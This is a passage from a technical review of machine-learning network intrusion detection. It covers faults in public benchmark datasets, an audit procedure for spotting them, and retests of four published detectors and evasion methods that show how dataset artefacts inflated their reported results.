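Another of the case studies had a result similar to the Mirai one. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code, found 81.8% of the flawed snippets at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. A linear classifier with about one-eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3%. *Dos and Don'ts* therefore recommends including simple models, and methods that use no learning, in every evaluation.

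### The same question for host logs

Researchers have recently made such comparisons for anomaly detectors that read activity logs from individual computers instead of network traffic. These detectors build a graph of which programs started other programs, opened files or made connections. Most studies test them on logs from later DARPA programmes.

*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) describes a project that re-implemented eight provenance-based detectors and tested them on nine DARPA datasets, using 453 days of computing time. The full study is *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The team also built Velox, a much lighter model that ignores the wider graph. It predicts what kind of action links two connected items, such as a command and a file path, from their text, and a bad prediction counts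 as an anomaly. Velox matched the complex detectors with far less computation. One of those detectors was Orthrus, which the same group had developed, so they had little reason to favour this result.

Bilot and Pasquier ask whether the DARPA data are realistic enough for a better model to score higher, since the background activity is synthetic and the attacks are conspicuous. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, add that researchers usually check only whether the attacks are realistic, although attacks make up a small part of the logs.

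Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, used an even simpler rule, an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path did not occur in training. They compared it with Velox, two other published detectors and Theseus, a larger model of their own, on four DARPA datasets. The last two columns show average precision, which is high only if a detector ranks the attack programs near the top of its list of suspects.

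| Dataset | Descriptive fields filled in | F1, allowlist | F1, best learned model | Average precision, Theseus | Average precision, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.215 | 0.266 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.062 |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.551 | 0.088 |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets, though its scores were poor too. The learned models raised few alerts because their threshold was the highest score of any harmless program in the validation data.

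Theseus, the larger model, clearly beat the other learned models only on Theia, which had by far the most complete descriptions of programs, files and connections. Cadets has only 130 different commands for nearly 225,000 programs, which leaves a model little to learn from. With other settings, Theseus's average precision on Theia ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, well above the 0.088 of its nearest rival. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Theseus's threshold to 60% of the original value, its F1 rose to 0.62, more than twice that of the allowlist, with fewer false positives. They found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so the result shows the model's potential rather than the performance a user could expect. The four datasets also differ in their attacks and background activity, so richer descriptions may not fully explain Theseus's lead on Theia.

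An allowlist of familiar programs works best where harmless activity is repetitive. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared DARPA logs with those of a real computer. Over 96% of programs in the DARPA data had less than 20% unfamiliar log entries, but only about 65% did on the real computer. About 20% of the programs on the real computer had only unfamiliar entries, so an allowlist would probably raise many false alarms there.

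Learned detectors also performed poorly on company data. Five of them had an average AUC of 0.61 on a real attack that hijacked computers for cryptocurrency mining and 0.57 on one that stole information. Xiao and colleagues also staged attacks on isolated test machines. Training the detectors on logs from a real user's Windows computer instead of the Windows test machine lowered their average AUC on the test machine from 0.87 to 0.60, apparently because the user's harmless downloads and connections resembled the attacker's. But on the Linux test machine, training on the more varied Windows logs raised the average from 0.51 to 0.64.

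## Measuring dataset quality: an audit of seven datasets

Researchers found the faults described so far by examining one dataset or one model at a time. Flood and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work on any dataset with both flows and raw packets, and tried theirs on seven. Three of these were CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and ISCX 2012, an older dataset from the same university. UNSW-NB15 contains attacks from a commercial traffic generator, and CTU-13 has 13 recordings of computers that researchers deliberately infected with bots. Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT come from testbeds with connected devices such as thermostats.

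Flood and colleagues looked for "design smells", a term borrowed from programmers, who use it for signs of poor design in software. A smell is a reason to look more closely at a dataset but does not by itself invalidate a study's results.

### Checklists

Most earlier attempts to judge datasets relied on checklists. *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) compares 34 datasets on 15 properties, and Goldschmidt and Chudá downloaded 89 and recorded 13 properties of each. These lists help researchers find datasets with a particular feature, such as raw packets. They are weak tests of quality, because a dataset can have every listed property and still be badly made. CIC-IDS2017 met all eleven of its creators' criteria, by their own account, even though it has wrong columns and a flood attack that did not work.

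Brussen (2021) found in *Measuring the quality of publicly available synthetic IDS datasets* that there is also little agreement on what belongs on such a list. Brussen then looked for a link between the design of six datasets and how hard they were to classify. Only the complexity of the attacks and the variety of the benign traffic seemed to matter.

*Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) proposes comparing the statistics of staged traffic with those of real traffic. This test is more demanding, but it requires a suitable recording of real traffic, and researchers stage traffic largely because they can't get one. Flood and colleagues therefore designed an audit that requires little besides the dataset itself.

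### One flow from each group

A single attack class can contain tens of thousands of flows or more, far too many to read. Flood and colleagues assume that flows with the same destination port and the same number of bytes in each direction show the same behaviour. The manual part of the audit has four steps:

1. Group the flows of one attack class by bytes sent, bytes returned and destination port, allowing for small variations.
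2. Pick one flow at random from each group.
3. Find that flow in the packet capture, using its addresses, ports and timestamp.
4. Answer six questions about it, and sample more flows if an answer is unclear.

| Question | Answer that raises suspicion | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the label describe what the flow does? | No | Wrong labels |
| Does the flow come from the attacker's network or go to the victim's? | No | Unclear ground truth |
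| Do different groups share properties that benign traffic lacks? | Yes | Highly dependent features |
| Do the groups differ mainly because of network faults, such as lost packets? | Yes | Artificial diversity |
| Does one group contain more than 25% of the class? | Yes | Poor diversity |
| Did the attack run to completion? | No | Traffic collapse |

In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the table of flows lists thousands of password-guessing attempts against the file-transfer service, but the packets show that a typical attempt was only a request to connect followed by a refusal. The attackers had targeted a closed port, so they never sent a password. This is an example of traffic collapse, in which a mistake in the set-up reduces a whole class to one trivial exchange. Poor diversity is a milder fault, in which the attack works but the attacker repeats it with the same settings against the same target.

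Artificial diversity is harder to notice because it makes a dataset look more difficult than it is. If every attack flow were identical, a detector would score 100% and people would suspect that the task was trivial. A few broken connections may lower the score to 99.7%, which makes the task look hard but nearly solved. In CIC-IDS2017, the attacker sent exactly 7,920 bytes in 8 of the 11 Heartbleed flows (72.7%). After Flood and colleagues corrected the data, the figure was 100%, so faults had caused all the variation in the number of bytes sent.

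### Turning the warning signs into numbers

Reading packets is slow, so Flood and colleagues also devised an automatic measure for each warning sign. Artificial diversity is the only one that requires the packet capture. They check whether the share of packets that a machine had to send again is far above 3%, which ordinary traffic rarely exceeds. The other five measures use only the table of flows, with every column rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For an attack class C with |C| flows:

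Unclear ground truth = (flows to a port on a list of background services) / |C|

Wrong labels = (flows whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label) / |C|

Highly dependent features = the highest F1 that any single column achieves

Poor diversity = Σ (|Cᵢ| / |C|) × sᵢ

Traffic collapse = the largest pᵢ

The list of background services has 14 ports, including those for looking up internet names and setting clocks. For wrong labels, the measure compares each flow with its four nearest neighbours in the table. For the last two measures, a standard algorithm first sorts the class into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on. The program then draws about 100 random pairs of flows from each cluster and calculates how similar they are. The average similarity in cluster i is sᵢ, and pᵢ is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.95. (The published formula for poor diversity also divides by the number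 of clusters. That contradicts the description in the text and would make many of the published scores impossible, so it is probably a misprint.)

All five measures run from 0 to 1, and a higher value is more suspicious.

**The best single column.** Take an invented test set of ten flows, four of them attacks. The program trains a separate random forest on each column:

| Column | Flows flagged | Attacks among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
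|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Packets sent | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Window size | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The measure is the highest of these scores, 0.89 for window size. Someone who knows the attack must then decide whether window size is related to it. A high score for packets sent would be less worrying if the attack were a flood.

**Near-identical pairs.** The similarity of two flows A and B is the cosine of the angle between them, treating each flow's columns as coordinates:

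similarity = (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

If A is (0.8, 0.6) and B is (0.6, 0.8), both have length 1 and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. This exceeds 0.95, so the pair counts as nearly identical. If five pairs from one cluster have similarities of 1.00, 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.80, four of the five exceed 0.95, so p is 0.8, and the average similarity s is 0.944. If a second cluster has p = 0.2 and s = 0.802, the class's score for traffic collapse is the larger p, 0.8. If the first cluster contains three-quarters of the flows, the class's score for poor diversity is 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.802 = 0.91.

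### What the packets contained

Like the password guessing, the backdoor class in ToN-IoT and the data theft in Bot-IoT targeted closed ports. Other attacks, such as the GoldenEye flood in CIC-IDS2017 and the cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, targeted services that were secure against them. According to the ISCX 2012 documentation, the attackers used Slowloris, a tool that ties up a web server with unfinished requests, but Flood and colleagues found only ordinary requests in the packets.

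Detecting a failed attack can be useful, but the label should identify it as a failure. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and found none showing awareness of the failed attacks. Failed attempts also look almost identical to each other, which makes leakage under a random split worse.

Some of the traffic labelled as attacks was ordinary background traffic. Computers constantly use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up website addresses, and ToN-IoT consistently labels these lookups as attacks. They make up 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class and 28% in the cross-site scripting class. Yet the denial-of-service class scores only 0.03 on the automatic measure for unclear ground truth. Both figures could be right if only about 5% of that class's flows worked.

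The UNSW-NB15 documentation defines the class "Generic" as attacks on a type of encryption, but the flows in that class are mostly DNS records. CTU-13 has much more detailed labels than the other datasets, but some operating-system updates are still labelled as malicious adware. For the infiltration class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whole stages of the attack are labelled as benign, and copies of benign flows are labelled as attacks.

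Industrial-control datasets have similar problems. Nearly 90% of those reviewed in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) contain attacks that someone actually carried out, but many of their labels only mark a broad stretch of time as "attack". The labels apply to flows in some datasets and to packets or sensor records in others, so the same F1 score on two datasets can measure performance on quite different tasks.

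The benign traffic has problems too. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (2018), which introduced Bot-IoT, describes its testbed as realistic and its attacks as diverse. Flood and colleagues found that the vast majority of the attack traffic came from high-volume attacks such as floods, and they put the benign share at 0.00013%. That percentage is probably a slip, because *Detecting Botnet Attacks in IoT Environments* (2020) reports 477 normal and 3,668,045 attack records in the condensed version of the dataset, a benign fraction of 0.00013, or 0.013%. On this version, a program that labelled every flow an attack would be 99.987% accurate. A 30% test set would contain only about 143 benign flows, so one false alarm would raise the false-positive rate by 0.7 percentage points.

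CIC-IDS2017 has plenty of benign flows, but they can be repetitive. Its file-transfer traffic consists of several thousand downloads of the Wikipedia article on encryption, as Flood noted in a doctoral thesis that extends the audit (*Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, 2025).

### One column is often enough

The audit's published scores show how often a single column separates an attack class from benign traffic with an F1 of at least 0.95:

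| Dataset | Attack classes with a score | Classes that one column separates |
|---|---|---|
| ISCX 2012 | 5 | 1 |
| CTU-13 | 12 | 5 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 2 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 12 | 9 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 | 10 |
| Bot-IoT | 4 | 4 |
| ToN-IoT | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 38 |

Flood and colleagues found that few of the best-performing columns had a clear connection to the attack. The best example is DoS Hulk, a web-server flood in both CIC datasets. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a forest that used only the sender's initial window size identified this attack almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, a forest trained on the same column recognised no Hulk flows. If window size were a property of the attack, it should have helped in both datasets.

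The way a testbed is set up can also accidentally let a detector classify a whole dataset from one column. Brussen describes earlier work by Serentellos in which the source port alone gave nearly perfect results on CTU-13, because the infected machines ran Windows XP, their host ran Linux, and the two systems choose source ports differently. Time-to-live has a similar effect in UNSW-NB15. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) mentions attack classes that a detector can recognise because their flow duration is zero.

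Flood and colleagues suggest also testing a suspicious column by changing its values slightly and seeing how quickly the score falls. They trained a forest to recognise a web attack in ISCX 2012. The forest was nearly perfect and relied mainly on the total bytes in each direction, but small changes to those two columns quickly lowered its F1. An attacker could make such changes by padding the messages, without altering the attack.

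### Are ordinary datasets any better?

To check whether high scores on these measures are common in other datasets, Flood and colleagues applied the four measures that don't require network data to 12 datasets from ODDS, a public collection for testing anomaly detectors. Most of the collection is real data, such as mammograms, satellite images and handwritten digits. The measures raised flags about a third as often as on the intrusion datasets.

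That ratio depends on which scores the authors considered serious, and they give no fixed cut-offs. Applying the same cut-offs to all the published scores gives a more detailed picture:

| Measure | Cut-off | Intrusion classes | ODDS datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent features | at least 0.95 | 38 of 65 | 1 of 12 |
| Traffic collapse | at least 0.95 | 31 of 65 | 1 of 12 |
| Wrong labels | above 0.10 | 20 of 67 | 5 of 12 |

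Intrusion datasets look much worse than ordinary ones for dependence on one column and for repetition, and these differences are large enough that the exact cut-off hardly matters. The ordinary datasets look slightly worse for wrong labels, but their labels may not actually be worse, because this measure also rises when a class is hard to tell apart from its surroundings. The audit acknowledges this, reporting that the ODDS datasets with high scores for wrong labels tended to be the ones on which anomaly detectors did badly.

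The comparison also can't separate the effect of staging from the effect of studying networks, because mammograms differ from network flows in many ways besides being real. A collection of real, labelled network attacks would be a better control, but the study had none.

### How far to trust the measures

Flood and colleagues designed their measures without looking at CTU-13 so that they could use it as a test. The port list did poorly, with a false-positive rate of about 20%, because some of the malware in CTU-13 uses DNS and other services listed as harmless. The list may also be too strict for UNSW-NB15. About 80% of the flows in its reconnaissance class involve Portmap, a service that reports which other services a machine offers, and Portmap's port is on the list. Querying Portmap is a sensible way to scout a target, so part of that class's score of 0.84 may come from false positives.

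The results for CTU-13 also depended on the choice of benign traffic. The dataset has a small set of flows confirmed as normal and a much larger set of unfiltered background traffic. Flood and colleagues first used the confirmed flows, then repeated two measures on ten classes with the background traffic. The best single column still had an F1 of 1.00 for the port scan, the attempted spam and the three floods. For the other five classes, all bots that injected advertising or contacted their controllers, the F1 fell from 0.83–0.96 to 0.50–0.76. These five classes had looked easy to detect partly because the confirmed benign traffic was so limited.

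The score for wrong labels changed even more, rising from at most 0.02 to at least 0.89 for five of the ten classes, although the labels were the same. The score is also unreliable for very small classes. In a class with two flows, at most one of a flow's four neighbours can share its label, so the class would always score 1.

The similarity measure ignores the overall size of the values, so a flow with values (0.8, 0.6) counts as identical to one with (0.4, 0.3). Its scale is also misleading, because rescaled columns are never negative. If 80 columns contained only independent random numbers between 0 and 1, two flows would have a similarity of about 0.75, so a score of 0.80 for poor diversity is less alarming than it looks. The authors chose 0.95 as the threshold for near-identical flows because it corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which they describe as 10% of the maximum. Without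 negative values, the largest possible angle is 90 degrees, so 18 degrees is 20% of the maximum.

Traffic collapse is perhaps the least reliable measure, because it detects repetition rather than failure. Bot-IoT's data theft attack scores only 0.67 even though it was sent to closed ports, while a working attack repeated with the same settings can score 1. Bot-IoT's floods also have low scores (0.37 and 0.50), even though the authors single the dataset out for its huge number of nearly identical flows. One explanation is artificial diversity from retransmissions, which made up over 34% of the dataset's packets. Retransmissions also made up over 15% of packets in CIC-IDS2017, and some of these may be the duplicates that Pekar and Jozsa removed from that recording.

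Because of these problems, the measures are useful only for finding classes whose packets someone should inspect by hand. The manual findings are better evidence, but they also depend on judgement. Flood and colleagues checked one another's work but did not ask the datasets' creators to confirm the findings.

### Other ways to measure quality

Duplicate rows allow a stricter check that needs no threshold. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) looks for rows that are identical in every column except the label. Suppose ten such rows include seven benign flows and three attacks. Any detector that judges flows separately must give all ten the same label, so it can classify at most seven correctly. If it catches the three attacks, it also raises seven false alarms. Adding up these counts over a whole dataset gives the highest accuracy such a detector can reach, and the lowest false-positive rate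 it can have if it misses none of these attacks.

On most of the datasets in that study, the highest possible accuracy was between 98% and 99%. For CIC-IDS2017 and two other intrusion datasets, the best results were within 0.15% of the limit, so a better model could gain almost nothing. According to the study, two intrusion datasets have such high unavoidable false-positive rates that they may be unsuitable for tuning a realistic detector. These limits apply only to a given set of columns, because extra columns could distinguish the identical rows.

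El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend two general measures of variety. The Vendi score estimates how many different items a collection contains, so 100 copies of one flow score 1 and 100 completely dissimilar flows score 100. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, such as those of the same column in two datasets. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on datasets with better scores on such measures transfer better to other data. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-Based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (Chen, Tran and colleagues, 2021) also treats variety as part of data quality, along with correctness and comprehensiveness, but tests its approach only on logs from individual computers.

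These checks are easier when a dataset's creators publish enough material. Lewandowski (2023), in *Guidelines and a Framework to Improve the Delivery of Network Intrusion Detection Datasets*, asks creators to release the raw packets and the scripts that produced every column and label, and to keep correcting the dataset after publication. Goldschmidt and Chudá distinguish faults that creators can avoid, such as poor documentation, from those they cannot, such as a recording becoming outdated as networks and attacks change.

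### Generating varied attacks

*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) argues that low diversity comes partly from network protocols, which make machines exchange packets in fixed patterns. Flood and colleagues accept that a flood attack will be repetitive, but they think the datasets are more repetitive than they need to be. In every denial-of-service attack they examined, the target stayed the same throughout.

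To show what was possible, they used DetGen, a traffic generator that Flood had helped develop. DetGen runs scripted interactions between isolated containers, lightweight stand-ins for separate computers, and lets the user control conditions such as connection speed. They generated floods with 60 combinations of page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and attacker bandwidth (1 to 50 megabits per second), while the Hulk attack in CIC-IDS2017 had only one. The score for poor diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.89, about the middle of the range for the ODDS datasets, and the score for traffic collapse fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

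Flood later tested the idea with a different measure, called spectral input complexity. A neural network first compresses each flow to 16 numbers, and simple models then try to predict each number from each of the others. R² again measures how well each prediction fits. Flood calculates the score from the eigenvalues of a graph, but their sum simplifies to an average over all pairs:

complexity = average of (1 − R²)

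A score near 0 means that the numbers largely determine one another, as they would if the flows formed a few tight clusters.

| Data | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), by digit | 0.23–0.59 |
| Real internet traffic between Japan and the US, by port | 0.02–0.26 |
| Attacks in CIC-IDS2017 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Varied floods from DetGen | 0.14 |

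The comparison with real traffic is rough because that traffic comes from a major international link rather than an office network, and Flood had to use a different flow tool for it. The comparison between floods is more reliable. Hulk in CIC-IDS2017 scored 0.03 and the varied floods scored more than four times as high, so floods need not be as uniform as they are in the public datasets.

The varied floods were also harder to detect. A random forest that used only packet sizes had an F1 of 1.00 for Hulk in CIC-IDS2017 but 0.68 for the varied floods. However, Flood also replaced the testbed's benign traffic with the real internet traffic, so some of the drop may come from the background, which had made a large difference in CTU-13 as well.

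DetGen runs in real time, so two hours of traffic take two hours to generate, and someone has to decide what to vary. Random page sizes prevent a detector from memorising one page, but they don't necessarily match the pages that attackers choose. Flood recommends that dataset creators use more of the settings that attack tools already offer. The port scanner Nmap, for example, has options for changing its timing, scanning technique and detectability, but the scans in all the audited datasets were simple and repetitive. Flood and colleagues also advise creators to record normal use of whatever service is under attack. If only attackers visit a certain page, a detector can learn to recognise the page instead of the attack.

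## Four published results tested again

The audit found that many attack classes are repetitive or easy to recognise from a single column. This affects research only if published conclusions depended on it, so Flood and colleagues tested four published results again. Two came from their review of 38 papers, and papers in that review cite the other two. Flood says in the thesis that these were good papers the team found early on, and that the team examined no others in such detail. The count therefore leaves out no unsuccessful retests, though Flood accepts that four cases are too few to be rigorous.

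### A flood detector and one web page

LUCID is a neural network that detects floods sent by many machines at once. Doriguzzi-Corin, Millar and colleagues (2020) designed it to run on cheap devices. It receives each flow as a grid with one row per packet and 11 columns, including packet length, time since the first packet and window size. They left out addresses and ports so that the network could not learn to recognise particular machines. The network slides 64 filters over the grid, each covering three packets at a time, and keeps the strongest response from each. It has only 2,241 adjustable parameters. They reported that it was as accurate as the best earlier systems and took a fortieth of the processing time. Its F1 on the flood in CIC-IDS2017 was 0.997.

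In that dataset, every denial-of-service attack requested the Apache web server's default page. Leaving aside errors by the flow tool, the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows, and no benign flow had a reply of that size. A detector could therefore find nearly every attack by checking the size of the reply.

Flood and colleagues compared LUCID with a random forest that received only three numbers per flow: total packet size, total TCP size and duration. Both methods used the first ten packets of each flow, which gave LUCID about 100 numbers.

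| Detector | F1 | Recall | Share of benign flows passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 0.997 | 0.9988 | 0.9953 |
| Forest with three features | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.9960 |
| The same forest, failed connections removed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of both detectors' errors were on failed connections, and the forest scored perfectly once these were removed. The last row makes the forest look better than it is, because the team removed the kind of flow the forest had misclassified and gave no LUCID score for the cleaned data. Still, the result suggests that the remaining 0.3% came from failed connections rather than hard-to-detect attacks.

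LUCID's packet-by-packet detail brought no measurable benefit on this recording. Flood and colleagues say they cannot judge how LUCID would perform in more realistic conditions. They expect similar results on the two other recordings in the original study but did not test them. They also did not time the forest, so their results do not challenge the claim about LUCID's speed.

The original paper contains a more demanding test. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues trained LUCID on ISCX 2012, where a botnet produced the flood, and tested it on CIC-IDS2017, where the attackers used a different tool. LUCID missed about 17% of the attacks. When they trained it on a mixture of three datasets that included CIC-IDS2017, it missed only 0.06% of the attacks in that dataset. The 17% is a better guide to how LUCID would handle an unfamiliar flood, though they don't report how many false alarms it raised in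 that test.

### Disguising attacks in UNSW-NB15

The second result concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker can change any pixel in a photograph freely, but the columns of a flow table limit one another. For example, a UDP flow cannot have TCP flags, because TCP is a different protocol. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) tested whether such limits protect intrusion detectors and concluded that they do not.

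Their method, AJSMA, needs full access to the neural network under attack. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate how a change to each column would affect the network's scores for "benign" and for every attack class.
2. Choose the column that does most to make the flow look benign, and raise or lower its value.
3. Check the change against rules learned from the training data, which allow a column to go with a protocol only if some training row combines them. If the method changes the service to one that requires TCP, for instance, it also switches the protocol to TCP and clears any columns that TCP flows cannot have.
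4. Repeat until the network labels the flow benign or the method has changed too many columns.

Sheatsley and colleagues reported success rates above 95% on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, about as high as on images. In one run on NSL-KDD, their method changed about four columns per flow. When limited to five randomly chosen columns, it still succeeded about half the time.

UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015 and has nine attack classes. Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and time-to-live columns alone separate its attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Neither column has an obvious connection to how the attacks work.

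The testbed explains both patterns. In the "Exploits" class, the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic, and the time-to-live can reveal the operating system, as it did in CIC-IDS2017. The attacks and the benign traffic also had different proportions of TCP and UDP. This can happen in any testbed where attacks and benign traffic involve different machines or come from different software, unless someone checks that such details match.

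Flood and colleagues used these columns to disguise attacks in a much simpler way. They changed every attack flow to UDP, adjusted the round-trip time columns to match, and replaced the time-to-live values with benign ones. AJSMA's rules allow these changes, and making them requires no access to the detector. The table shows the average success rate of each method. The AJSMA figures come from a later version of the work, published in 2022.

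| Method | Network that AJSMA had access to | Other neural networks | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJSMA | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.166 |
| Changing protocol and time-to-live | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Flood and colleagues could not reproduce the original evaluation exactly, so the two rows refer to different sets of models. Still, the gap for decision trees is very large. AJSMA tailors its changes to one network, so they may not affect the columns that another model uses. The simple disguise probably works on all the models because they learned the same artefact.

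UNSW-NB15 is therefore useless for ranking evasion methods, since three lines of editing give a perfect score. AJSMA might still be the better method on data without such an obvious weakness. The retest did not cover NSL-KDD, but Sheatsley and colleagues had noticed something similar there. AJSMA kept changing the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raising the number of files accessed. The researchers found that IRC and higher file counts were both far more common in benign rows.

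Neither experiment shows that an attacker could evade a detector on a real network, because both only edit rows in a table. An attack on a web server that needs a TCP connection would not work over UDP. Attackers can set the time-to-live of their own packets, but not that of the server's replies, which UNSW-NB15 also records. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that such limits offer some protection. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard method broke rules learned from intrusion and phishing data. In one of these domains, forcing the examples to obey the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy.

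### Learning a new attack from 100 examples

Also using UNSW-NB15, Singla, Bertino and Verma tested a detector they proposed in 2020, which was meant to learn a new kind of attack from very few examples. They split the dataset into a large source set, with benign traffic and eight classes of attack, and a small target set, with benign traffic and the ninth class.

The paper uses adversarial domain adaptation, which trains two neural networks against each other. The first converts each flow into a short list of numbers and uses them to classify it as benign or malicious. The second uses the same numbers to predict whether the flow came from the source or the target set. Training also adjusts the first network to make the second less accurate, which pushes it towards representing old and new attacks in the same way. What the first network learned from the eight familiar classes may then help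 it classify the ninth.

Flood and colleagues reproduced this experiment with 100 examples from the target set, and the method beat an ordinary neural network by 6 percentage points. But they found that the ninth class was not really new. The three most common combinations of packets sent and packets returned in the Exploits class also account for 40% of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes. Many of these flows look identical. So when Exploits is the new attack, the source set still contains much the same traffic under other labels. Much of the overlap comes from attacks that had no apparent effect.

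They repeated the experiment after removing source flows whose packet counts appeared in more than one class. They also deleted the time-to-live and round-trip-time columns that could on their own identify attacks with an F1 above 0.7. These changes removed so much of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance data that only Exploits could still serve as the new attack.

| Model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, modified data |
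|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 60 passes through the data | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| Ordinary network, 1,000 passes | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Domain adaptation | 0.880 | 0.835 |

The lead over the first network fell from 6 points to 1.5. Longer training alone closed almost half of the original gap, so part of the method's lead came from comparing it with an undertrained network. The longer-trained network scored higher than domain adaptation only on the modified data, and by less than one point. The table gives each model's best result, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

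The modifications lowered domain adaptation's score by 4.5 points and the longer-trained network's by only 0.4. This suggests that domain adaptation had benefited much more from the overlap or from the deleted columns, but the team removed both at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The original paper also left the mix of benign and malicious flows in the source set unclear, so Flood and colleagues had to choose their own.

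The experiment is still flawed, because recognising familiar traffic under a new label is much easier than recognising a new kind of attack. One could reasonably defend the method itself on the grounds that domain adaptation is supposed to exploit similarities between attacks, so removing the most similar flows was bound to hurt it. Real attacks of different kinds may well have traffic in common. Flood and colleagues do not blame Singla and colleagues for the mistake, since anyone would expect classes with such different names to contain different traffic.

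### CADE and the timestamps

CADE also deals with new attacks, but it only has to notice that a flow belongs to no class it knows. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, train a network to map flows to points in a small space, so that flows of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. CADE then finds the centre of each class. For a new flow at distance d from a centre, it calculates

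score = |d − m| / MAD

Here m is the median distance of that class's training flows from the centre, and MAD measures how much those distances typically vary. If m is 2 and MAD is 0.4, a flow at distance 5 scores 7.5. CADE treats a flow as new if it scores above 3.5 for every known class, and it lists the most distant flows first for an analyst to check.

Yang and colleagues tested CADE on one day of benign traffic and three attacks from CSE-CIC-IDS2018: password guessing against the remote-login service SSH, the DoS Hulk flood, and infiltration. They left each attack out of training in turn and measured how well CADE found it. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 and 0.65 for two rival methods. They calculated all of these scores as if the analyst stopped at the best possible point in the list, which nobody would know in practice.

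One column was the time of the flow. Each attack in this dataset happened within a short period, so flows from an attack left out of training have times that no attack in the training data has. The benign flows in the training and test sets came from the same day, so their times were similar. On a live network, all traffic arrives after the training data, so a detector that relied on the time could treat benign flows as new too. Flood notes that times can be useful where traffic follows a daily or weekly rhythm, or for models that relate flows to one another, but CADE does not relate flows in this way.

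Flood and colleagues ran CADE with and without this column, on both the original dataset and the version corrected by Liu and colleagues. The table gives CADE's F1 score for each attack when that attack was left out of training. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

| New attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
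|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.869 | 0.497 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.054 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.956 | 0.830 | 0.312 | 0.665 |

The first column reproduces the published average of 0.96. Flood and colleagues describe performance as "severely degraded for all but the original setup". This is true of the original data without times, where the score for infiltration drops from almost 1 to 0.05, but misleading for the corrected data, where CADE detects two of the three attacks almost perfectly without using times.

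The wrong labels that the audit found in the infiltration class probably explain much of this difference. No detector could reproduce such labels from the behaviour of the traffic, but the time column may have helped CADE match them. CADE no longer needed the time column when the labels were better.

CADE's failure on SSH password guessing is real. If the retest used the original scoring, an F1 of exactly zero means that CADE put none of these flows on the analyst's list, because even one would have raised the score above zero. CADE must have measured all of them as close enough to a known class. Flood and colleagues don't investigate why. The published F1 for this attack evidently depended on the time column, and how well CADE detects a new attack depends heavily on the attack.

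The original team came close to discovering the problem. CADE includes a tool that picks out the columns that make a flow look new. The supplement to *CADE* reports that the tool picked 18 columns for one infiltration flow, including the time. The supplement calls the time the "only mis-selected feature" because it doesn't indicate the nature of the attack. Given the retest, the tool may well have correctly identified the time as a column the network was using. Yang and colleagues' code page still explains how to reproduce the results on this dataset and doesn't warn about the time column.

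The retest does not affect CADE's results on malware. CADE's average F1 on Android malware was also 0.96. In a trial with a security company, Yang and colleagues trained it on 10 families of Windows malware and tested it on 160 others, and it scored 0.95.

### What 38 papers took for granted

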